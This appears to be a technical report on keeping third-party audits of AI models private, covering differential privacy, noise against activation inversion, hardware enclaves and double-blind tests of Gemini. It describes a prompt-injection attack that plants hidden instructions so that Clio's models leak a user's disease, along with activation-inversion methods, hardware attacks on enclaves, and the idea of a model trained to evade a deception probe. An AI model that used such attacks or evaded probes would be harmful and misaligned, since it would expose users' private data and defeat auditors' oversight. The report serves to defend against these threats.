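*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025) found that large groups of conversations gave results similar to individual conversations on broad questions, such as which occupations use AI most. Large groups suit the example audit less well, because a two-sentence description of 50 conversations is unlikely to mention one false claim. But the developer could report how many conversations the probe flagged in each group, and the auditor might learn from these counts that lies are concentrated in medical advice.

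Clio's protections have no mathematical guarantee, and Annamalai and colleagues built an attack that bypasses them. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their disease. The attacker sends Claude 49 copies of a message that mentions these details and contains hidden instructions for the models inside Clio. If the minimum group size is 50, Clio keeps the group only if the target's conversation joins it. The hidden instructions make the larger model mention the disease in its description of the group. In one version, the description looks like a harmless request for a paper linking covid-19 to that disease.

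The researchers tested this on their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 public chats and invented targets. With Claude models running the pipeline, an attacker who answered only when confident named a disease for 17 of 100 targets and was right each time. With Qwen models, the attacker answered for 65 and was wrong once. These runs skipped the final grading step, but in a separate test, this kind of grading missed major leaks. More data made the attack harder. Against the Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded on 26% of targets when the dataset held 1,000 chats, but only 2% when it held 100,000.

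Outside auditors would be well placed to plant conversations, since they know when a study will run and can open ordinary accounts. In the pilot, Anthropic's staff reviewed every group by hand before sharing it, and a third-party privacy audit reported that testers "were unable to reidentify any users". Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider researchers who plant conversations. With 250,000 conversations per study, the risk was probably small, but it depended on how hard it is to plant enough messages.

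### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result. Let *M* be a procedure that turns a set of conversations into a result, with some randomness. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one conversation, and any collection *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*) + δ

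A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.5, exp(ε) is about 1.65. If a result has a 10% chance of appearing when a user's conversation is left out of the data, it has at most about a 16.5% chance when the conversation is included. Anyone who sees the result therefore learns little about whether that conversation was in the data, no matter what else they know or what messages they planted.

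A common way to achieve this is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds random noise from a bell curve to every released number. For ε below 1, it is enough for the noise to have a standard deviation of

σ = sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where the sensitivity is the furthest that replacing one conversation could move the true result. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the square root is 4.84, so σ is 9.69 times the sensitivity.

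Suppose the developer wants to release one activation from the example model. Activations have no maximum size, so the developer first clips them by shrinking any vector longer than 1 to length 1. Two clipped activations can point in opposite directions, so the sensitivity is 2, and each of the 8,192 numbers needs noise with a standard deviation of about 19.4. The noise vector is then about 19.4 × √8192 ≈ 1,750 long, while the activation has a length of at most 1. For a linear probe whose direction has length 1, the score contains a signal no larger than 1 and noise with a standard deviation of about 19.4.

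The same privacy costs almost nothing when the result covers many conversations:

| Released result | Sensitivity | Noise in each number |
|---|---|---|
| One clipped activation | 2 | 19.4 |
| Average of 10,000 clipped activations | 0.0002 | 0.0019 |
| Number of flags among 10,000 conversations | 1 | 9.7 |
| Mean of 10,000 scores between 0 and 1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Each row assumes the developer releases only that result. Releasing several results weakens the guarantee, so the parties also need a limit on the total.

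For the example audit, a noisy count would be nearly as useful as the exact one. The audit tests the claim that fewer than 200 of 10,000 responses are lies, and the noise would usually change the number of flags by fewer than 20, about as much as drawing a different sample of conversations would. The auditor reads the flagged conversations on the developer's systems, so the individual scores can stay there too, and only the noisy count has to leave. Differential privacy doesn't protect the conversations from the auditor who reads them, and any figure the auditor takes away from that reading needs its own noise.

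Breaking the results down by topic is harder. If each conversation belongs to one of 20 topics, replacing a conversation can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1. The sensitivity is therefore √2, so each count needs noise of 13.7. With about 100 flags, the average topic has five, so most of the table would be noise. With 250,000 conversations and the same flag rate, the average topic would have 125, and real differences between topics would be visible.

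Protecting a user who has many conversations requires more noise. Razeghi (2026) distinguishes between protecting one record and protecting everything from one user in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*. If one person could have 20 conversations in the example, the sensitivity of the count would be 20 and the noise would be 194, about as large as the limit of 200 lies. The developer can avoid the extra noise by including only one conversation per user.

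Researchers have also applied differential privacy to written summaries. *Urania* (2025) describes groups of conversations using only keywords that several conversations share. Razeghi points out that Urania's guarantee covers each conversation rather than each user, and that its groups may not match from one analysis to the next, which would be a problem for an auditor comparing two versions of a model. Razeghi's own system, DP-SPIN, starts from a fixed list of concepts. It gives each conversation a total weight of at most 1, spread over the concepts mentioned, then caps each user's total and adds noise to the sums. A language model writes the report from the noisy sums alone, so this step can't weaken the privacy guarantee.

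The list of categories has to come from public or separate data, because adding noise to a number doesn't hide the label next to it. If a category called "lawsuit over a bakery fire in Leeds" came from a conversation, the label alone would reveal what that conversation was about.

### Adding noise to activations

A developer might add weaker noise that carries no useful guarantee, hoping it would stop inversion and leave a probe working. Most of the evidence comes from split inference, in which a user's device runs the first layers of a model and a server runs the rest. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that noise strong enough to hide the tokens usually makes the remaining layers produce gibberish. In an audit, the developer can avoid this problem by adding noise only to the auditor's copy, which leaves the model's own calculation untouched. The experiments below did not measure how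 well a probe works on the noisy copy, which is the important question for an audit.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues compared several defences at layer 4 of LLaMA-2-7B. The results for clinical notes are typical. Low perplexity means the model still predicts text well from the altered activations.

| Defence | Tokens recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 17.3 |
| Gaussian noise, scale 0.1 | 69% | 21.4 |
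| Gaussian noise, scale 0.5 | 27% | 4,222 |
| Keeping the 256 main directions out of 4,096 | 83% | 26.5 |
| Random projection to 256 dimensions | 13% | 5,213 |
| Trained bottleneck of 256 numbers | 54% | 60.1 |

Projecting activations onto their main directions barely protected the text. Identifying one of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens takes only 15 bits, and 256 numbers hold far more than that. The random projection looks attractive for an audit, where perplexity doesn't matter, but it was tested against a classifier that guessed each token from the projected numbers. An attacker who could run the model and knew the projection could project the activation of every candidate token and look for a match.

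The trained bottleneck passes each activation through a narrow layer that Noorbakhsh and colleagues trained to hinder an attacker while keeping the model's predictions accurate. It protected unusual words better than common ones. From one airline review, the attacker learned the airline and that the staff were friendly, but not the route. Even at the strongest setting, attackers recovered more than half of the sensitive words. The paper's comparison lists 51% for clinical notes, which matches the result for the attacker used in training. A new attacker recovered the 54% shown in the table.

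That difference is much larger for some other defences. When Noorbakhsh and colleagues added a learned adjustment to each activation, the attacker used in training recovered about 50% of tokens, but a new one recovered more than 85%. The adjustment was reversible, so it had hidden the information from the first attacker without removing it. Bell found the same problem with noise concentrated in directions that hide a prompt while changing the model's predictions as little as possible. On Mistral-7B, an attacker who ignored the shape of the noise picked the right prompt out of 500 only 7% of the time, but one who knew which directions were noisy disregarded them and was right every time. A developer should therefore test any defence against a new attacker who knows exactly how it works.

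Bell also tried 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise across five models. No setting both kept the model's top prediction the same at least half the time and limited the best attacker to identifying the prompt at most half the time. On GPT-2, equal noise in every direction still let the inverter recover 23% of prompts exactly and 95% of tokens. Noise scaled to how much each coordinate affects the model's predictions cut this to no prompts and 1% of tokens, but ruined the predictions. Bell improved this tradeoff only by training a new kind of model that keeps what it needs for prediction in a small part of each activation, and this model was worse at predicting text.

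Dong and colleagues tried other kinds of interference on Llama-3-8B, using the inverter that doesn't need the model's weights. They measured usefulness with a multiple-choice exam, on which the model normally scores 65% and guessing scores 25%. When they set at least 70% of each activation's numbers to zero, the model did little better than guessing, but the reconstructions still scored above 70 out of 100 for similarity in meaning. They also added noise to the input vectors. Noise at a scale of 0.01 cut the exam score to below 40% but hardly affected the inverter. Raising the scale to 0.05 stopped the inverter, but it also lowered the exam score to the level of guessing.

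Their test of differential privacy shows why a developer should always state ε. At ε = 5,000, the model lost only a little accuracy and the attack worked as well as before. That ε allows a probability to change by a factor of up to exp(5,000), which is effectively no limit.

### Why 4-bit weights did not stop inversion

Developers often round weights to four bits to save memory, but this does not prevent an attacker from recovering text from the activations. A model with 4-bit weights can still compute activations at higher precision, and it produces practically the same activation whenever it reads the same text. An attacker who runs the rounded model reproduces the rounding effects when testing candidate tokens, so the right token still matches. An attacker without the weights can train an inverter on the rounded model's activations.

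Rounding a model's weights can move the activations of different prompts further apart. In the last layers of three models, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the closest pair of prompts was 1.5 to 2.1 times as far apart with 4-bit weights as with 32-bit weights. Wider gaps help the attacker, because inversion fails once errors exceed half the gap between candidates. Dong and colleagues' inverter scored an F1 of 88.6 on a 4-bit model and 88.8 on the original, while the model's exam score fell from 65% to 62%. The attacker may not need to train a new inverter for the rounded model. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes an inverter that learned to recover prompts from the responses of the original Llama-2-7B and still reached an F1 of 60 on a 4-bit version.

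Rounding the released activations discards information, but much can remain. At one bit per number, an activation from the example model still holds 8,192 bits, enough in principle to identify about 480 tokens. In tests on image models, *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) found that rounding made reconstructed faces worse, but blurred palm lines were still visible in reconstructions from 3-bit activations at an early layer. At a deeper layer, only faint traces remained. Depth gives less protection in language models. Dong and colleagues suspect this is because language models' layers all have the same width, whereas image classifiers usually narrow towards the output and lose detail.

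## Running the audit inside a hardware enclave

Redaction, rounding and noise limit what the auditor receives, but they don't protect the auditor's test questions. The operator of an ordinary server can read everything in its memory, so a developer running the audit could read the questions, and an auditor running it could copy the weights. An enclave prevents both because even the machine's operator can't read the enclave's memory. Both sides can load their secrets into it after agreeing on what it will output.

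Outside testers have used an enclave to put secret questions to a commercial model, though they received only its answers. In a separate trial, capturing activations took about a third longer inside an enclave than outside one. Enclaves are weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. They also do not protect against a badly chosen program that both sides have approved.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

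The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip that supports enclaves. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip's public key, so an outsider can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues point out that the other guarantees all depend on these secrets. Those guarantees fail if the secrets leak or if the manufacturer mishandles its own certification keys.

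Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory. An operator who copies the memory or removes the disk gets only encrypted data.

Even with encryption, the auditor can't see what the software inside the enclave is doing. The software could be forwarding every question to the developer. So as the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next before handing over control, starting with the firmware and continuing through the operating system to the audit program. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The chip signs the list of hashes, and this signed list is called an attestation report.

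Before sending any data, an outsider checks four things in the report:

- The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
- The report contains a random number that the outsider has just chosen, so the operator can't reuse an old report.
- Every hash matches the software that the outsider expects.
- The report includes a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The outsider encrypts data with this key, so the operator can't show a report from one machine and collect the data on another.

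A matching hash is useful only if the outsider knows which program produced it. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, meaning the code always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can build the program and compute the hash themselves. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) warns that without a reproducible build, whoever compiles the program could add a function that reveals the other side's data, even if the published source code is harmless. The paper accepts a careful comparison of the compiled program with its source as a substitute.

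Large language models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor and need their own protection. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to offer this protection. The main processor encrypts its memory and everything it exchanges with the GPU, but the GPU computes on unencrypted numbers internally, so its arithmetic runs at full speed. The auditor needs attestation of both chips, because a protected main processor does little to protect the questions if it passes them to an unprotected GPU. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source design for running language models in enclaves, combines both attestations in one signed token.

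### An audit from launch to deletion

Suppose the auditor in the example wants activations for its 2,000 prompts without showing the developer the prompts. The following steps combine Trask and colleagues' procedure with the method that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend for releasing keys.

1. The auditor and the developer agree on the model version, the signals to collect and who will receive them. Each can supply a mock version of its secret, such as a dummy model or invented prompts, so that the other can write and test code.
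2. One of them rents a machine and launches the enclave. Whoever launches it can switch it off but gets no other privileges.
3. Each side requests its own attestation report and checks it. Neither has to rely on the other's verdict.
4. Both upload their code and review what the other has submitted. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved it.
5. The developer copies the encrypted weights to the machine, where they remain unreadable without the key. The enclave sends an attestation report to the developer's key server. The server checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
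6. The auditor checks that the enclave is still running the approved software, then encrypts the prompts so that only this enclave can read them.
7. The enclave runs the model, averages the activations at the four agreed layers and sends the auditor the resulting 131 MB.
8. The enclave wipes the prompts, weights, activations and key-value cache, then shuts down. Both sides keep the attestation reports as a record of which software ran.

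The key server needs as much protection as the enclave. A cloud company's built-in key service is convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the service's rules and release the key. The developer can run the server itself, but must then build one that stores keys safely and checks attestation reports correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe generating the key inside the enclave so that it never leaves. They cite a RAND report that requires this for models so dangerous that governments might try to steal them.

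Unlike a public service, an audit needs the key only briefly, so the developer can keep the key server offline, connect it when the audit starts and log each use. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time step at startup, so it doesn't slow down individual prompts. Companies are also trying to standardise the rules for releasing weights. OPAQUE has proposed a format that locks weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

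### The 2024 trial with public stand-ins

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran a trial with GPT-2 on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, using only five rows of biology data. It was mainly a test of whether two organisations could agree on what to run. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds. People spent the rest of the time writing, reviewing and approving the computation.

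The outside researcher could see GPT-2's entire architecture during the trial. This was harmless for a public model, but a commercial developer would have objected. Participants also found the process too technical and wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without requiring people to read the certificates.

### The 2026 tests of Gemini

Two tests announced in August 2026 involved real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents them as the first of their kind on a commercial model. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's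 AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The tests ran in Google's cloud, and AVERI's used a machine with an Intel processor and a single H100. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the enclave hid both the prompts and the model's responses from Google DeepMind. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses but did not receive activations. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI sent its findings to Google confidentially and that nobody published a safety score for the model.

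Isaac and colleagues say that contracts and no-log promises have long protected test questions. An enclave adds the most when the questions are especially sensitive, such as a government's about cyberattacks. It also makes good results easier to believe. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people cannot fully trust an evaluator's independence or results if the evaluator has no privacy from the company it is testing.

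### Approving code that neither side can read

Both sides have to approve the code, but each may want to keep its own code secret. The program that runs Gemini reveals the model's architecture, and an auditor's program may reveal how the auditor grades answers. If each side hides its code, neither can tell whether the other's program steals data.

Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking the code into small public pieces. A program that runs a language model consists largely of standard operations from open-source libraries, such as adding or multiplying matrices. The operations aren't secret, but their order and dimensions may be. The developer can hide parts of the program as long as those parts call only functions on an approved list. None of these functions can connect to a network or write data where it could leave the enclave. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden lines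 when the developer submits them, and the enclave attests to the result.

For example, a hidden line that multiplies two matrices would pass, while one that opens a web connection would fail. The auditor would know that the hidden code can't send the questions to Google, but not how many matrices Gemini multiplies. The auditor can hide parts of its own code under the same rule.

The approved list doesn't control what hidden code puts into the approved output. If the developer gets a copy of that output, its hidden code could encode the auditor's questions as digits in a table of scores. The AVERI test avoided this by sending the output only to AVERI. The list also can't show that the audited model is the one customers use, because a safer model substituted for it would call the same functions.

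The test of Gemini fell short of this design in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. First, Gemini's software still used some proprietary functions, because rewriting it to use only open-source ones would have taken too much work. The testers therefore could not inspect all the code or check it against the list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement. Second, Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the finished files because building them requires Google's private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

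Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. This arrangement protects well against accidental leaks, but much less well against a company determined to read the questions, because AVERI had to trust Google at several points. The 2024 trial was better in this respect because Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestation, and neither owned the model or the questions. *OpenPcc* requires this separation, so the company running the service cannot also vouch for it.

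*OpenPcc* compares six earlier designs for private use of language models, including Apple's and Google's, and finds no complete system with reproducible builds, which would let an outsider rebuild the software from source and check it against what is running. An auditor can partly compensate by requiring an independent company to verify the attestation, which is easier to arrange than rewriting a model.

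### Capturing activations in an enclave

The test closest to an audit of activations used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. Pour Demain, a policy group in Brussels, ran the model in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and captured its activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclave, report that confidential mode made the run 33% to 38% slower. They say the usual slowdown from serving a model in this mode is 5% to 7%.

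Most of the extra time comes from how vllm-lens reads activations. The main processor controls the GPU by sending it instructions, and generating one token takes hundreds of them. To save time, the software normally records the whole sequence once, then replays it for each token with a single instruction. vllm-lens attaches hooks, short pieces of Python code that copy the activations as each layer finishes. A replay runs entirely on the GPU and skips this Python code, so vllm-lens has to turn off the recording. The processor then sends every instruction separately, and each one has to cross the encrypted connection.

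Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that confidential mode increases the time to send one instruction from 7.4 to 26 microseconds on Blackwell, the generation of GPUs after the H100 and H200. If a token takes 500 instructions, sending them separately takes 3.7 milliseconds normally and 13 milliseconds in confidential mode. The slowdown is smaller on the older GPUs in the GLM-5.1 run, where confidential mode only about doubles the time per instruction.

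McCann-Sayles and Verma give full timings for three configurations:

| How the model ran | Outside an enclave | Inside an enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded instructions, no hooks | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Separate instructions, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Separate instructions, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

These timings appear to come from a different model, because the table lists GLM-5.1 separately, at 6.7% without the tool and 33.4% with it. The second row shows that the hooks add little. Nearly all of the enclave's overhead comes from sending instructions separately.

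The table also shows that the enclave causes less of the slowdown than giving up recorded instructions, which made the model 3.5 times slower even outside an enclave. With the enclave added, the run took almost five times as long as ordinary serving. A tool designed for enclaves could avoid much of this slowdown by sending instructions separately only for the layers it reads. The example audit reads four of 80 layers, so the software could keep recordings for the other 76.

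Processing the 10,000 stored conversations in the example should take less compute than generating new text. A model can read an existing conversation in a single pass, but it generates a response one token at a time. Reading all the conversations would take about 10,000 passes, while generating 10,000 responses of 400 tokens each would take about 4 million steps.

The amount of data is also less of a problem than the number of instructions. Verma and Drean found that the usual fast method for moving data from the main processor to a Blackwell GPU dropped from 56 GB per second to between 4 and 11 in confidential mode, while an ordinary, normally slower method reached 15. If speeds are similar in the other direction, copying one layer's activations for all 10,000 conversations (160 GB) would take between 11 and 40 seconds, and copying all 80 layers would take between 15 minutes and an hour.

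### What other audit work costs

The overhead can fall well outside the 5% to 7% given for ordinary use. *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reports less than 7% for most typical queries and almost none for large models with long texts. Trask and colleagues give less than 5% for the Gemini system, but they cite NVIDIA's 2023 figure rather than their own measurement. Verma and Drean, who work for the company that supplied Pour Demain's enclave, found that the delay between tokens on Blackwell grew by 1% to more than 100%.

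The slowdown from confidential mode depends heavily on how busy the GPUs are. With one short request at a time, confidential mode increased the delay between tokens by 118% for Kimi K2.6, a large model spread over eight GPUs. With 32 long requests at once, the increase was 49%. Each step has the same fixed overhead in both cases, but the second case gets more work done per step. Auditors can therefore reduce the slowdown by sending prompts in large batches rather than one at a time, when the audit allows it. Software designed for enclaves also reduces the slowdown a lot. The 1% figure came from such software, while the Kimi figures came from software that wasn't designed for enclaves.

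An enclave slows audits that retrain the model more than audits that only run it. For Llama 3.3 70B, which is about the size of the model in the example, Verma and Drean found that training ran 21% slower when they updated all the weights. It ran 30% slower with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. LoRA does less arithmetic per step but needs almost as much coordination between the chips, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of each step.

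Even the highest of these overheads seems acceptable for an audit, since a developer might run one only a few times a year. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle now. Pour Demain's run was a collaboration between a policy group and an enclave supplier, so it doesn't show whether a developer would agree to share activations this way.

### Linking the result to the model in use

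An auditor may approve one version of a model while customers get another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes using enclaves to rule this out. During the audit, the enclave hashes the weights, test code and questions, signs the hashes together with the result, and publishes the signed record in a public log. The log reveals neither the weights nor the questions.

When a customer later sends a prompt, a second enclave loads the developer's model and computes its hash. If the hash differs from the one in the log, the enclave stops. Otherwise, it returns the answer with a signed statement that the audited model produced it. In the example audit, this would be stronger evidence than comparing log-probabilities, because changing a single weight changes the hash. But this check works only if the developer also serves its customers from enclaves. Some developers may soon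 do so. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. They ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Generating the example request's 2,000 responses of 400 tokens each would take five days in the enclave, compared with about an hour on the GPU.

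Running the audit cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor outside an enclave with the GPU. The enclave roughly doubles that, so most of the extra cost comes from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a protected GPU to cost as little as five times as much as ordinary use, and Verma and Drean's later measurements suggest that it could cost much less than that.

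The prototype also had to round the model's weights to four bits to fit them into memory. The rounded model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge exam, compared with 58.9% for the original. Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave do the rounding and sign a record of it. This proves that the rounded model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike, so a developer that serves the original to customers would be relying on an audit of a somewhat different model. A GPU enclave with enough memory to hold the original avoids the problem.

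### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks on the encrypted memory of Intel and AMD server chips. In each, the attacker fits a small device between the processor and its memory. These chips always encrypt the same data at the same address identically, so an attacker who watches the traffic can recognise repeated values, and one who can alter it can put old values back. WireTap and TEE.fail also recovered keys that Intel chips use for attestation. With such a key, a dishonest operator could show the auditor a valid attestation report while running the test on an unprotected machine.

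Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to prevent attacks that require physical access to the machine. That is reasonable for a company renting a server from a large cloud provider, whose staff have little reason to tamper with it. It is less reassuring for an auditor whose questions are in the developer's own data centre, as AVERI's were. Moving the machine to a third party's building protects the questions better but leaves the developer's weights on hardware that someone else can open. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's standard for the most dangerous models requires enclaves that resist physical attacks. For those models, the parties would also need guards, locks and cameras around the machine.

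Chip makers can fix some other weaknesses with new firmware. An attestation report includes the firmware's security version, so the auditor can refuse to send data to a machine that lacks the latest fixes. But outsiders can't inspect the firmware itself. In *Challenging the boundaries of CC*, security researchers at CENSUS tested protected GPUs in the cloud and found firmware that nobody could independently verify and a signing process that concentrated trust in the vendors. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect.

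Using several makers' chips only partly reduces the dependence on any one maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on different hardware, so that anyone who trusts at least one of the makers can believe the result. But each repetition puts the weights and the questions on another machine, and one broken enclave is enough to leak them. An audit with public questions and an open model could safely be repeated this way, but one in which both the questions and the weights are secret should probably use a single type of chip. Computing on encrypted data would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but it is still far too slow for large models.

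ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, considers confidential computing a significant extra layer of defence despite its vulnerabilities and lack of security certifications (*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*, 2025). For an audit, that means using an enclave alongside a confidentiality agreement and strict limits on the output, so that a compromised chip does not expose everything.

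### Larger models and many machines

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, enough for 40 billion weights at two bytes each. The example model needs 140 GB for its weights alone, so it does not fit on one. The largest commercial models need many GPUs, and the connections between those GPUs need protection too.

The GPUs in the GLM-5.1 run did not have this protection. Verma and Drean explain that confidential mode on that generation isolates the GPUs as a group but leaves the links between them unencrypted. When a model is split over eight GPUs, they exchange partial results several times for every token, and anyone who tapped the links could read numbers that make up the activations. Blackwell encrypts these links, but the slowdown is larger when a model is split over more GPUs. With one request at a time, Kimi K2.6 kept 59% of its normal speed on four GPUs and 46% on eight.

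Encryption doesn't hide when the chips communicate or how much data they send. The team that ran the 2024 trial warned that such timings could reveal proprietary details once an audit runs on a large cluster. Trask and colleagues list two next steps: running audits on clusters of many machines and hiding the model's architecture from the auditor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use, and audits of the largest models are a clear example.

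### What approved software can send out

An enclave stops its operator from reading the memory, but it delivers whatever the approved program releases. If both sides approve a program that exports one layer's activations for every token of users' conversations, the auditor will receive those activations over a secure channel and can try to recover the text. Similarly, if the program returns the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix, the auditor can try to recover the weights. In both cases, the attestation report will correctly confirm that the approved program ran.

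Commercial services that use enclaves have also come under suspicion. Miller describes how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' prompts to many providers, then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. This doesn't prove that anyone broke Phala's hardware, since a secret can also leak through faulty software inside an enclave or on a machine that handles the prompt beforehand.

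Hiding the auditor's methods from the developer makes it harder to control what information leaves the enclave. If the auditor's deception probe runs inside the enclave on users' conversations, the developer never sees the probe's direction and can't train the model to evade it. But the developer also can't test the probe on sample conversations, so it could miss a probe that is submitted as a deception probe but actually detects whether users are pregnant.

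The two sides could have the enclave test the probe first. The developer would supply invented conversations, half with pregnant users and half with other users, and the enclave would reject any probe whose scores separated the two groups. This would catch only probes that reveal traits the developer had thought to include. The developer could also ask for a noisy count of flagged conversations instead of individual scores, which would protect each user even if a probe passed the test by mistake. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes building such limits into the audit system. It describes the enclave hardware as ready for use, but the software that would select and release the signals still has to be built and tested.

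## Setting what auditors may run and what may leave

An enclave enforces whatever limits the developer and the auditor approve, so they must choose carefully which operations the auditor may run, on which layers and whose text, and what comes back. They must limit the number of results as well as the type, because an auditor who can request one harmless-looking number thousands of times can rebuild the activation behind it. For the example audit, a 10 MB cap on everything that leaves would be enough, provided that the only results about users are ten noisy counts.

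### What researchers say they need

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts access into five kinds: sampling text from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and receiving background information such as the training data. It also reviews which kinds 66 safety papers used. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, none relied on an API alone. Fourteen used models built by the researchers' own organisation, and nine used open models. The 15 papers that tested models' behaviour needed much less access, and five of them used only an API.

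Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all at universities, said that access strongly influenced which projects they pursued. Eight complained that APIs withheld basic facts about the models. One published study attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, but the author later learned from several sources that the model had never had such training.

The research API that Bucknall and Trager recommend would provide information about each model, logits, control over token sampling, continued access to old versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models. Their core list leaves out activations, although interpretability research depends on them. In 2023, their interviewees thought interpretability methods were still too immature for safety evaluations, and they disagreed about whether an API could ever support interpretability research. One said researchers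 currently needed "everything", including full access to the code. Another thought researchers could map where things happen in a model without learning the numerical values, but a third warned that this would still reveal the number and sizes of the model's components.

The most useful point in their classification for an audit is that a researcher can train a probe without seeing the activations it learns from, because the training can run on the developer's side. The example request is for 131 MB of activations from the auditor's own prompts, to build a deception probe. The auditor could instead send the labelled prompts and the training code, and get back the probe's scores on those prompts at each layer. The auditor couldn't then search the activations for something unexpected, so this works best for auditors who already know which method to use.

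Developers can also give different auditors different interfaces. Bucknall and Trager suggest reserving the most sensitive access for the researchers a developer trusts most, and having a board independent of the company's own research judge each proposal. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) offer an "Access–Risk Matrix" for such decisions in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI. The matrix helps the parties identify and reduce the security risks of third-party access.

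### Sending the experiment to the model

Researchers can already run interpretability experiments remotely on open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library, NNsight, for writing the experiments, and a service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), that runs them. NNsight converts the researcher's code into an intervention graph, which records each operation and where it reads from or writes to the model. NDIF runs the graph alongside the model and returns only the values the researcher marked with a "save" command.

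One of their examples sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 while the model reads "The truth is the". This reverses the meaning of the output, so the model produces a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment takes three lines of code but returns far more data than it needs. It saves a logit for each of 128,000 tokens at every position in the prompt and sends them all, more than half a million numbers, to the researcher's computer, which picks the top token. With an open model this only wastes bandwidth, but with a secret one, thousands of such outputs would disclose the last weight matrix up to a change of basis. Picking the token on the server would avoid both problems.

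Returning less data can also make experiments faster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model over many people's computers and sends activations to researchers who want to change them. The two performed similarly on ordinary requests, but NDIF was much faster in experiments that changed activations, because it made the changes and calculated the results on the server.

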